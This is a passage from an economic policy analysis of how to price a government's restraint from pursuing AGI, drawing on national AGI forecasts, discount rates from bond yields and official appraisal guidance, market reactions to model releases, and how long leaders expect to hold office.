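Inferring a state's forecast from its conduct has a further problem, because spending depends on how much the state values AGI as well as when it expects AGI to arrive. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year purely to get AGI. By the rule in the previous section, that spending is equally rational if the government expects AGI in two years and values it at about $290 billion, or expects it in 25 years and values it at $3.6 trillion.

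**The United States.** Recent administrations have described leadership in AI as a strategic necessity, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has said publicly that the government takes the possibility of AGI seriously. Negele and colleagues cite these statements along with export controls on chips and support for new data centres and power plants. None of this implies a particular arrival year, because a government would restrict chips whether it expected AGI in 2028 or simply wanted its companies to sell more software than China's.

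The AGI arrival dates that people usually associate with Washington come from AI companies. By early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. These executives see new models before anyone else and have been more accurate than most about recent progress, but they also have investors to attract. Officials hear their predictions, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the officials believe them.

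**The European Union.** The EU has given the clearest official date, but its conduct matches its forecast the least. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." Approaching human reasoning is a looser milestone than AGI, so 2026 should not go into the formula. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission also expects that the next generation of frontier models may be a leap towards AGI.

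Europe nevertheless has about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and Negele and colleagues conclude that its plans do not match the speed and scale of the competition. They urge the Commission to ask for a report on preparing for AGI, which it would be unlikely to need if EU institutions already planned for AGI to arrive within a year or two. The EU's working forecast is probably much later than its president's speech suggests, or it doesn't have one.

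**China.** Many specialists doubt that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts the country's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The government's "AI+" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, finance and consumer goods. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports that panellists broadly agreed that the programme treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, and to emphasise self-reliance and the spread of AI through the economy.

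Beijing's conduct mostly fits this view. AI Futures' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its writers would probably have heard by August if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a top priority. *AI 2027* had predicted roughly this for mid-2026. The update's writers stress that they are not China experts.

The opposing case rests on official documents and statements by Chinese companies. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, discussed AGI in April 2023. The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, includes the instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing does not need to choose between AGI and diffusion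 because it is combining them in one state-directed project. It cites the launch of DeepSeek-R1 and a statement by the head of Alibaba that AGI is a certainty.

The Alibaba quotation is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes, just as a prediction from OpenAI is weak evidence of what the White House believes. The plan is better evidence, but exploring a path is a modest instruction, and the plan's next sentence calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel, with applications driving improvement. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic seems to have the better case on government policy. There is no clear public evidence that senior Chinese officials expect AGI soon.

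Even so, China would not necessarily accept a low price. Beijing may hold back because it thinks AGI is distant, because it cares more about factories than about AGI, or because it cannot get enough chips. The first two reasons would lower the price under an agreement that allowed ordinary applications, but a chip shortage might not lower it much, since a government short of chips can still want AGI badly. A low price might also not last. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, was thankful in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem focused on AGI, and worried about what would happen if that changed late.

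**Britain, the Gulf states and India.** Britain wants to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker" and funds its AI Security Institute generously. The United Arab Emirates is a major investor in the American Stargate data-centre project, and Negele and colleagues cite reports that several of its leaders, including Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, are "true believers" in AGI. This evidence is stronger than anything comparable from Britain, but it is second-hand and undated. Saudi entities have signed large contracts to rent computing power to American companies, which makes commercial sense whenever AGI arrives. India's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises computing power, domestic models and training, and would make sense under almost any forecast.

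Surveys of researchers by country are a weak substitute because they are few and old. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for AI that outperforms humans at every task was 30 years among respondents from Asia and 74 among those from North America. The usual descriptions of Washington and Beijing suggest the opposite order. Either national attitudes have changed since then, or researchers' views are a poor guide to their governments' views.

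When the evidence is this thin, using two forecasts is better than choosing one. For China, an analyst might put an illustrative 30% weight on Beijing expecting AGI within about two years and 70% on it expecting AGI in about 25. If China counts as a leading state with a prize of 100 units, the expected price at a 3% discount rate is 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 48, or about 61. The real price would probably be close to either 92 or 48, so an offer of 61 would be too generous if Beijing expects AGI late and would fail if it expects AGI soon.

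### Turning a forecast into an arrival rate

The rule that λ is 0.693 divided by the median works only for a forecast with a median. More generally, if a forecaster gives AGI a probability p of arriving within t years, the constant rate that fits is

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t.

In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives between 10 November 2026 and the end of 2027 ranges from 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. Over those 1.14 years, a 35% chance means an arrival rate of 38% a year, a 50% chance means 61%, and a 65% chance means 92%. (A rate of 92% a year gives only a 60% chance of arrival within a year, because the rate applies at each moment only if AGI has not arrived yet.) At a discount rate of 3%, the forecasters' disagreement hardly changes the leading state's price, which is 93 at the low end of the range and 97 at the high end.

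The expert panel's median arrival date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 50% they give for 2050 and the 75% they give for 2065. That happens around 2057, 31 years from 2026, which means a rate of 2.2% a year and a price of 43. Ignoring the condition would shorten the wait to 24 years, raising the rate to 2.9% and the price to 49.

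A constant arrival rate of 2.2% a year fits this forecast reasonably well, though it slightly overstates the chance of early arrival. It implies an 81% chance of arrival by 2100, close to the experts' 80%, and a 25% chance by 2039, compared with their 20%.

A constant rate fits Lifland's August forecast much less well. His median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, about 3.4 years away, which implies a rate of 20% a year and a 90% chance of arrival by late 2037. His own 90% date was October 2070, because he had allowed extra time for a shortage of training data and for mistakes in the model. Halstead similarly cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo allowed for much less delay, and his 90% date of April 2030 was slightly earlier than a constant rate would imply.

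A government that shares Lifland's uncertainty about when AGI itself will arrive could combine two arrival rates. Giving 65% weight to a two-year median and 35% to a 25-year median produces a 48% chance of arrival by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. This is close to his forecast, although it makes arrival in the first year too likely. At a 3% discount rate, the leading state's price is 77, compared with 87 using the median alone. The chance of late arrival matters even more to a latecomer, which can win the prize only if it has time to catch up.

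## Choosing a national discount rate from borrowing costs and official rates

An arrival forecast supplies λ, but the price also depends on the discount rate r. No government publishes the rate at which it discounts the benefits of AGI, so an analyst has to estimate r from rates used for other purposes. One is the interest rate a state pays on its debt. Another is the social discount rate, which a finance ministry prescribes for comparing the costs and benefits of public projects.

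### The interest rate on government debt

A government that can borrow at 3% above inflation can have $100 today by giving up $103 next year, in today's prices. If it cared much more about the present than that, it would keep borrowing until lenders raised the rate. If it cared less, it would pay off some of its debt. Its borrowing cost is therefore a rough measure of its impatience. (Very rough, because governments also run deficits during recessions, or because nobody wants to raise taxes before an election.)

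The estimate starts from a bond's yield, the yearly return to an investor who buys the bond today and keeps it until it matures. Ideally, the bond matures around when the state expects AGI. The estimate then subtracts expected inflation, because the prize of 100 units is in today's prices. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real (net of inflation).

The last step is to subtract the premium that lenders charge for the risk of default. Suppose they lend for a year at 12% and see a 5% chance of losing everything. Their expected return is about 6%, since 1.12 × 0.95 = 1.064. A government that agrees with them about the odds also expects to pay about 6%, so the rest of the 12% covers default risk and should be left out of the estimate of the government's impatience. Foreign lenders may charge a further premium in case the currency falls by more than they expect.

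The ten-year US yield was 5.07% in early December 2026 and the real yield was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The difference of 2.16 points is roughly the inflation investors expect. Default risk raises the yield slightly, but investors also accept a slightly lower yield because US debt is easy to sell, so a real discount rate of about 3% is reasonable.

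The table compares this with illustrative figures for an emerging economy. The last row gives the price each country would ask if it were a leading state with a median arrival time of ten years.

| Step | United States, December 2026 | Emerging economy (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year yield | 5.07% | 12% |
| Expected inflation | 2.16% | 5% |
| Real yield | 2.91% | 7% |
| Default and currency premiums | About 0 | 3% |
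| Discount rate | About 3% | About 4% |
| Price of restraint | 70 | 63 |

Skipping a step changes the emerging economy's price a lot. It falls from 63 to 50 if the premiums stay in the rate, and to 37 if expected inflation also stays in.

The method works badly for countries that borrow mainly in dollars. Analysts usually measure a country's default premium as the gap between its dollar yield and the American one. Subtracting that gap from the country's dollar yield leaves the American yield, whatever the country's government thinks about the future. The method also understates the impatience of a government that can hardly borrow. Such a government may need cash badly enough to accept an upfront payment that a government with the same forecast and easy credit would refuse.

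Yields also move for reasons largely unrelated to patience. They rose in the United States during 2026, and much of the rise came from expectations of higher short-term interest rates, according to three models described in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* also mentions stronger economic activity, the borrowing needed to finance it, and disrupted energy supplies. These explanations don't imply that the US government became less patient, so an average over several years is probably a better guide than the latest yield.

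China's yields are even harder to interpret, because limits on moving money abroad probably hold them down. Chinese savers can normally convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and state-controlled banks are the largest buyers of government bonds, so the government can borrow cheaply however impatient it is. The ten-year yield stayed below 2% for most of 2025, with inflation near zero. Used as a discount rate, that yield would make Beijing one of the most patient governments in the world, but nobody knows what it would be if savers could move their money abroad freely.

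### The rates governments prescribe for public projects

A social discount rate suits the formula better because it concerns the value of future public benefits. The table lists some official real rates and the year in which each government or bank set them.

| Government or bank | Rate | Date | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Green Book) | 3% | 2026 | For the first 30 years; previously 3.5% |
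| United States, regulations (Circular A-4) | 3% and 7% | 2003, restored in 2025 | A 2023 revision used 2% |
| United States, public investment (Circular A-94) | 7% | 1992, restored in 2025 | A 2023 revision used lower rates |
| France | 3.2% | 2021 | 1.2% plus 2% for risk |
| China | 8% | 2006 | As low as 6% for projects with long-term benefits |
| India | 14% | 2017 | Minimum economic return for metro railways |
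| Asian Development Bank | 9% | 2017 | 6% for some social and environmental projects |

The British rate is the newest. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended cutting it after a six-month review for the Treasury, whose Green Book is the official manual for appraising public projects. In September, Reuters reported that the Treasury would lower the rate as part of its plans to increase investment (*Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The chancellor then confirmed 3% in the Budget, according to the University of York (2026).

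Official American discount rates have changed with the party in power. The Biden administration lowered them in 2023, and the Trump administration returned to the older circulars in 2025. Americans presumably did not become less patient between those years, so an official rate seems to reflect more than the public's patience. It partly reflects how much a government wants to invest or regulate, since a low rate makes long-term projects and rules look better.

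Governments also disagree about what the rate should measure. The 7% in the American circulars is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax, which economists call the social opportunity cost of capital. The principle behind it is that a government should not take money out of the private sector for a project that earns less. The alternative, the social time preference rate, measures how much society prefers benefits now to benefits later. Britain switched from opportunity cost to time preference in 2003, according to HM Treasury. Time preference is usually the better choice for pricing restraint. A state that would invest its payment at 7% could use the higher rate, since the payment would grow faster while the state waited.

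The rates for China, India and the Asian Development Bank are high partly because they ration scarce capital. India's 14% is a threshold that metro projects have to meet, and it doesn't measure how much India prefers benefits in 2026 to benefits in 2036. China's 8% is a general rate for public projects, but it comes from a manual that two government bodies issued twenty years ago.

In Britain, the two methods give similar rates. Freeman and Groom report real government yields in June 2026 of 1.7% for ten years and 2.2% for 20 or 30 years. They recommend an official rate of 2% for risk-free benefits, and add 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the country is already doing well.

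### The Ramsey formula

Many official rates rest on a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on the economics of saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + μ × g.

Here δ is pure time preference, a preference for benefits simply because they come sooner, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Aversion to inequality, μ, measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If μ is 1.25, as Freeman and Groom recommend, it is worth 2.4 times as much. When an economy grows, future generations are richer than people today, so a government that cares about inequality gives less weight to future generations' gains.

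With a time preference of 0.5%, an inequality aversion of 1.5 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 0.5% + 1.5 × 2% = 3.5%. Britain's old rate was also 3.5%, but the Treasury used an inequality aversion of 1 and added 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom lower growth to 1.5%, raise inequality aversion from 1 to 1.25 and subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters, because a society that might become much poorer has a reason to save more. They round the resulting 1.875% to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, survey responses and other countries' guidelines.

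The formula can also update an old rate. China's economy was growing by more than 10% a year when its manual appeared. With the same time preference and inequality aversion as in the first example, growth of 5% gives a rate of 8%, and growth of 4% gives 6.5%. If Chinese planners reason roughly this way, 8% is probably too high now.

### How expecting AGI could change the rate

If AGI raised growth to 10% a year, the same formula would give 0.5% + 1.5 × 10% = 15.5%. A government that expects AGI may therefore expect its people to become much richer, which would justify discounting later benefits heavily. With a median arrival time of ten years, raising the discount rate from 3.5% to 15.5% would cut the leading state's price from 66 to 31.

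That calculation is usually wrong because fast growth starts only when AGI arrives. The formula for the price discounts over the years before arrival, when growth is still about 2%, so the right rate for those years is 3.5%. The higher rate applies when estimating the prize. At 3.5%, a benefit of 100 units five years after AGI is worth 84 units on the day AGI arrives, compared with 46 at 15.5%.

Growth could also accelerate before AGI, as less capable systems spread through the economy. If it rose to 4%, the rate for the waiting period would be 6.5% and the price would fall to 52. But faster growth is unlikely to cancel the effect of an early arrival date. If a leading state's median moves from 25 years to two, its price at a 3% discount rate rises from 48 to 92. Even a rate of 15.5% would leave the price at 69, and only a rate of about 37% would bring it back to 48.

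More fundamentally, the formula is meant for projects too small to change a country's growth rate, but faster growth is a large part of what a state wants from AGI. For the largest "transformational" projects, which may themselves affect growth, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials estimate the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate. For restraint, that would mean comparing how well off people would be each year with and without the country's own AGI, and finding the payment that makes up the difference. This method is better in principle, but it requires a forecast of national income after AGI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), finds that experts disagree mainly because they have different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of progress. Experts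 who agreed on an arrival date would therefore still disagree a lot about growth.

### What bond markets show about AI expectations

If investors expected AGI to bring very fast growth, the Ramsey formula suggests that real interest rates should already be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* for two extreme cases: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that kills everyone. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer or to die soon, so lenders would demand higher interest in both cases.

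Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link in 89 countries using real interest rates calculated from inflation forecasts. The long-run evidence from bonds is limited because the American data start in 1999 and contain only one non-overlapping 20-year period. All the evidence also comes from ordinary growth rates, and 30% growth is far outside that range.

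In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The theory could also be wrong about how people would react. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI mainly produced more of what people already buy, extra money would be worth less to them as they got richer. But if it produced something new, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save as much as they could to afford it. Fear of extinction might not reduce saving much either, since money is useful only if its owner survives, and people may plan for that case.

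Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how yields react to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The theory of Chow and colleagues predicts a rise.

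Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median AGI forecast on Metaculus had moved earlier or later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. To test whether this could be luck, they compared the result with those from 5,000 sets of random dates in the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce such an extreme result 0.7% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 4% of the time for a window of 30. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when they left out any one, two or three dates, or controlled for other economic news.

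The statistical result is fairly convincing, but its meaning is unclear. Under a standard model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Thirty releases would have taken nearly 1.5 points off expected growth, which is hard to believe in an economy growing about 2% a year. Neither the American stock market nor the shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reacted clearly to the same releases, which is also strange.

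Several follow-ups try to explain the fall in yields without assuming, as the conventional reading does, that investors had lowered their growth forecasts. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron argue, in Andrews and Farboodi's summary, that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the model releases, which is some evidence against this argument. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a complication by finding that yields fell after releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

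The economist Caleb Maresca has produced one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In the first, Maresca (2025) finds that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes the second, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. The rate falls because people who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets rush to save in safe bonds before AI takes their jobs. According to Blockworks, the first model puts interest rates at 16%, and Maresca regards the two results as the ends of the theoretical range. With a ten-year median, a leading state's price would be 30 at the 16% rate and close to 100 at the near-zero rate.

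Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect on interest rates. In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, reported in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% said AI would probably have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

Because theory and evidence are this divided, an analyst cannot infer from a government's bond yields when that government expects AGI. Low yields could mean that investors expect AGI late, or that they expect it soon and fear for their wages. An analyst who takes the discount rate from a current yield should not adjust that rate for AGI, because the yield already reflects whatever investors believe about AI, and an adjustment would count those beliefs twice.

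### Which rate to use

The borrowing cost is the better estimate of the discount rate for payments. A leading state that promises yearly payments will fund them through taxes or borrowing, so its real yield is a good measure of what the promise costs. A recipient with easy access to credit can use its own yield to compare a lump sum with a yearly fee. The official rate is the better estimate for the prize, especially if a finance ministry will review the deal, because its officials already use that rate to value distant public benefits. Neither rate accounts for the impatience of a leader who may lose office before AGI arrives.

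When the two rates disagree, how much the difference matters depends on when the state expects AGI. For China, a low yield might suggest a discount rate of 2%, while the official rate is 8%. If Beijing is a leading state and expects AGI in about two years, its price is 95 at the lower rate and 81 at the higher one. If it expects AGI in about 25 years, the prices are 58 and 26. The official rate is probably the better starting point because capital controls distort the yield, but it should come down to reflect slower growth. A rate of roughly 5% to 7% seems reasonable, though this is a judgement.

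The discount rate could also depend on the purpose of a state's AI programme. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of only 1.5% for projects that protect society in its worst moments, such as preparations for a pandemic, a war or a large terrorist attack. A defence ministry that wanted AGI mainly as protection against attack could argue for that rate, which would raise its price from 70 to 82 with a ten-year median. A ministry that wanted AGI for economic growth could not use the same argument, because growth brings the most benefit when the country is already rich.

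### How to spot a wrong rate

The most common error is probably mixing real and nominal figures, where nominal means before subtracting inflation. If the prize is in today's prices, the rate has to be real. Using the American nominal yield of 5.07% instead of the real 2.91% would lower a leading state's price from 70 to 58 at a ten-year median. The error is larger in countries with high inflation, and a clear sign of it is that the government seems to become less patient whenever inflation rises. Similarly, if the estimate jumps when a rating agency downgrades the country's debt, the rate still includes a default premium.

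Official rates often include a risk adjustment that the headline figure does not show, which makes it harder to notice when risk is counted twice. Britain's old 3.5% rate included 1 percentage point for catastrophic and other risks, and Freeman and Groom note that the guidance did not specify how much of this was for existential risk. An analyst who used that rate and also subtracted the expected harm from an AI catastrophe would count part of that harm twice.

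The 1% in the new British rate instead covers the risk that a project pays off mainly in good times, not the chance that it fails. A state should therefore still multiply its price by its chance of success, even if it uses the full 3%. But if it has already reduced the prize to the certain benefit it would accept in exchange for the gamble, it has fully accounted for risk and should discount at the risk-free 2%. At a ten-year median, a certain benefit of 100 units would then be worth 78 today, while discounting at 3% would wrongly give 70.

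## Adjusting for how long leaders expect to hold office

A finance ministry may discount the benefits of AGI at 3% a year, but the president or prime minister who signs the agreement could leave office long before AGI arrives. A leader who cares only about what happens in office gains nothing from a prize that a successor collects. If the leader has a yearly chance s of losing office, that chance works like a yearly chance that the prize disappears, so it adds to the discount rate. The leader's price for restraint is

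V × λ / (λ + r + s).

With an illustrative s of 15% and a discount rate of 3%, the leading state's price falls from 70 to about 28 if the median arrival time is ten years, and from 92 to about 66 if it is two. The drop is smaller in the two-year case because AGI has a 70% chance of arriving while the leader is still in office, compared with 32% in the ten-year case.

The calculation is different for a leader whose final term ends on a known date. If two years remain, the chance that AGI arrives before the leader leaves office is 50% at a two-year median and about 13% at a ten-year median. Discounted at 3%, the leader's price is about 49 in the first case and 13 in the second. An American president serving a last term in December 2026 has about two years left.

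Both calculations assume the leader receives the whole prize on the day AGI arrives, although most of the benefits would come later. If the 100 units stand for 3 units a year forever, a leader with an s of 15% would value the prize at only about 17 units on that day, and would accept less than 5 units today in exchange for restraint. But AGI might help a leader stay in power, and a leader who expected that could value it at more than 100 units.

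Real leaders may not discount this neatly. Streich and Levy (2007) observe in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* that political scientists have mostly borrowed the standard discounting model from economics and paid little attention to how people depart from it.

### How often leaders lose office

The best simple estimate of s comes from *Economic Growth and Political Survival* (Burke 2011), which used Archigos, a dataset of each country's effective rulers. In 160 countries between 1963 and 2001, at least one leader left office in 16% of country-years, not counting natural deaths and removals by foreign states. Democracies averaged about three leadership changes per decade and autocracies about one. The table converts these averages into prices for a leading state at a 3% discount rate.

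| Whose price | s | 2-year median | 10-year median | 25-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 0 | 92 | 70 | 48 |
| Average autocrat | 10% | 73 | 35 | 18 |
| Leader in the example | 15% | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| Average democratic leader | 30% | 51 | 17 | 8 |

If leaders cared only about their own time in office, democracies would therefore sell restraint for about half as much as autocracies at a ten-year median AGI timeline. The autocrat's s is a little too low for an elderly ruler because it leaves out natural death, which might add 3 percentage points for a man in his early seventies.

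Averages per leader are easy to misuse here. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, reports that leaders between 1875 and 2004 spent a mean of 1,523 days in office, just over four years, and a median of only 729. One in twenty lasted less than three weeks, and one in twenty lasted more than 16 years. The mean suggests an s of about 24%, but negotiators rarely meet the leaders who lasted three weeks. If one leader ruled a country for 16 years and four others ruled for a year each, the average leader would have lasted four years, but a visitor would have met the 16-year leader on 80% of days. Burke's figures avoid this problem because they count years rather than leaders.

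Anyone who needs an estimate for a particular country can use newer data. The version of *Archigos* on the University of Rochester's website runs to the end of 2015, and QoG's *Number of years the leader in office continuously* covers most countries up to 2023.

Leaders can also lower their own s. In *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021) studied about 3,400 leaders since 1875. Leaders who removed term limits while changing the constitution lasted about ten years on average, while those who changed it without removing them lasted about two. After controlling for other factors, removing the limits was associated with a more than 40% lower risk of losing office. A 40% cut would take s from 15% to 9% and raise the leader's price from 28 to 37 at a ten-year median. The true effect is probably smaller, because leaders have to survive for a while before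 they can abolish a term limit, and the analysis counts those earlier years as if the limit were already gone.

### What losing office costs

The formula assumes that leaders who lose office lose its benefits but suffer nothing worse. This is roughly right for most democratic leaders. Goemans and colleagues found that 93% of leaders who left by the normal rules suffered no punishment in the following year. Among those who lost power irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations, only 19% escaped punishment, while 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% lost their lives.

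So an autocrat may have a lower s than a prime minister and still worry far more about losing power. Suppose losing power would be as bad for a ruler as losing 200 units. A payment that reduced the yearly chance of losing power by one percentage point would then be worth 2 units a year to the ruler, on top of any benefit to the country. Payments can plausibly have such an effect. Burke estimated that an extra percentage point of economic growth lowers a leader's chance of losing office the following year by 1.1 percentage points, using changes in growth that came from commodity prices, export markets and the weather. A simpler comparison gave only 0.3 points. By the same reasoning, an insecure ruler would want more compensation for restraint that slowed the economy.

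How leaders lose office also affects their behaviour abroad. *The Politics of Diversion* finds that leaders with short time horizons are more likely to start conflicts, but only if they risk losing office unconstitutionally. A prime minister facing an election and a general facing a coup could have the same s and behave very differently, which is a good reason not to rely on s alone.

### Selectorate theory

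Selectorate theory is one explanation for why autocrats last longer. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the theory, which describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate and the coalition is a large part of it, while an autocrat may need only a small group of officers or party officials.

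A challenger can promise the leader's supporters more than they get now, but cannot credibly promise to keep them in the coalition after taking power. In the model, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of belonging to the new leader's lasting coalition. If a ruler needs 100 supporters (W) from a selectorate of 10,000 (S), that chance is 1%, so supporters stay loyal even when the ruler pays them little. The ruler can save the unspent money for an emergency. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this reserve helps these rulers stay in office longer, but they call this speculation because leaders in their model never lose office.

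The theory also implies that the form of payment a leader prefers depends on how many supporters the leader needs. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. Ten supporters would prefer to split the cash, at $100 each. A hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so the public good would keep them more loyal. On this logic, a ruler who needs few supporters would take cash or data-centre contracts over AI for public hospitals, even if the latter would do the country more good.

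The evidence for the theory is weaker than it first seemed. In a 2003 book, its developers tested it on taxation, growth, health and many other outcomes. To separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, which is closely correlated with it, they controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not explain. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that this has the same effect on the estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 28 of the 70 published results lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending.

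Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical criticism but argued from new tests that coalition size still predicts what governments provide. The dispute hardly affects the estimates of s, which come from counting how often leaders leave, whatever the reason, but it makes the prediction about hospitals and cash less certain.

A later version of the theory implies that s falls the longer a leader stays in office. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita argue that new leaders depend on people they do not yet trust and gradually replace them. As the remaining supporters become surer of their places, they defend the leader more firmly. A ruler in power for fifteen years would then have a longer horizon than a ruler in power for one year. Burke's results do not fit this well, since he found no significant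 effect of time in office after controlling for the leader's age and other factors.

Using data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, Melnick and colleagues found that the longer leaders had been in office, the fewer public goods they provided and the larger the share of benefits that went to their supporters. These effects were small compared with differences between political systems. A long-serving ruler might therefore be more willing to wait for the prize but care less about the public's share of it.

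### A cheap signature and an unpaid successor

A leader who expects to leave office soon will accept less money for a promise of restraint. In the running example with a ten-year median, a leader with an s of 15% would accept 28 units for a promise that costs the state 70. If a payer offers 40 units on the day of signing, the leader gains 12 and can spend the money before the next election, but the state loses 30.

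This leader has a 53% chance of being out of office within five years. The successor inherits the restraint, but the money has been spent and no more is coming. If the forecast has not changed, the chance at AGI is worth as much as it was before the signing: 28 units to a successor with the same horizon and 70 to the state. So the early payment that persuaded the first leader gives the second no reason to keep the promise.

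A yearly fee pays each leader who has to keep the promise, but impatience makes it expensive. A leader with an s of 15% would want about 5 units a year (18% of 28), compared with 2.1 for the state. At a discount rate of 3%, promising to pay that fee costs the payer 167 units today. The payer's own leader may not mind, since successors would pay most of it. A leader with the same short horizon would value the cost at only 28 units. For the same reason, the recipient should doubt that later leaders will keep paying.

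Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in much this way. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified it in December 2002 and promised that emissions between 2008 and 2012 would average 6% less than in 1990. Chrétien left office a year later, long before the target applied. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who had opposed the treaty and had strong support in oil-producing Alberta, won power in 2006 with emissions well above the target. In December 2011 Harper's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that meeting its commitments would cost about C$14 billion. The comparison with AI restraint is imperfect because nobody had paid Canada to sign. Harper could also argue for leaving on the grounds that the United States had never ratified the treaty and China had no binding target under it.

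Harper relied on different voters from Chrétien, which may matter more than the change of leader itself. Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, argues that states become less likely to ratify a treaty when a leader who supported it is replaced by one with a different base of support. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, raise the worry that frequent turnover makes it harder for democracies to give credible long-term promises. But Mattes's later research with Leeds, which she discusses in *Book Talk* (2023), suggests that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people generally assume. Canada's exit may therefore be a poor guide to how often successors leave treaties.

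Successors who leave a treaty also face consequences. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt uses data on all treaties registered with the United Nations to argue that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Other states could also penalize the leader personally. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a strategy in which they refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheats for as long as that leader stays in office. This gives voters a reason to remove the leader if doing so is easy enough. The strategy should work best against democratic leaders, who are the easiest to replace, and this partly offsets their shorter horizons.

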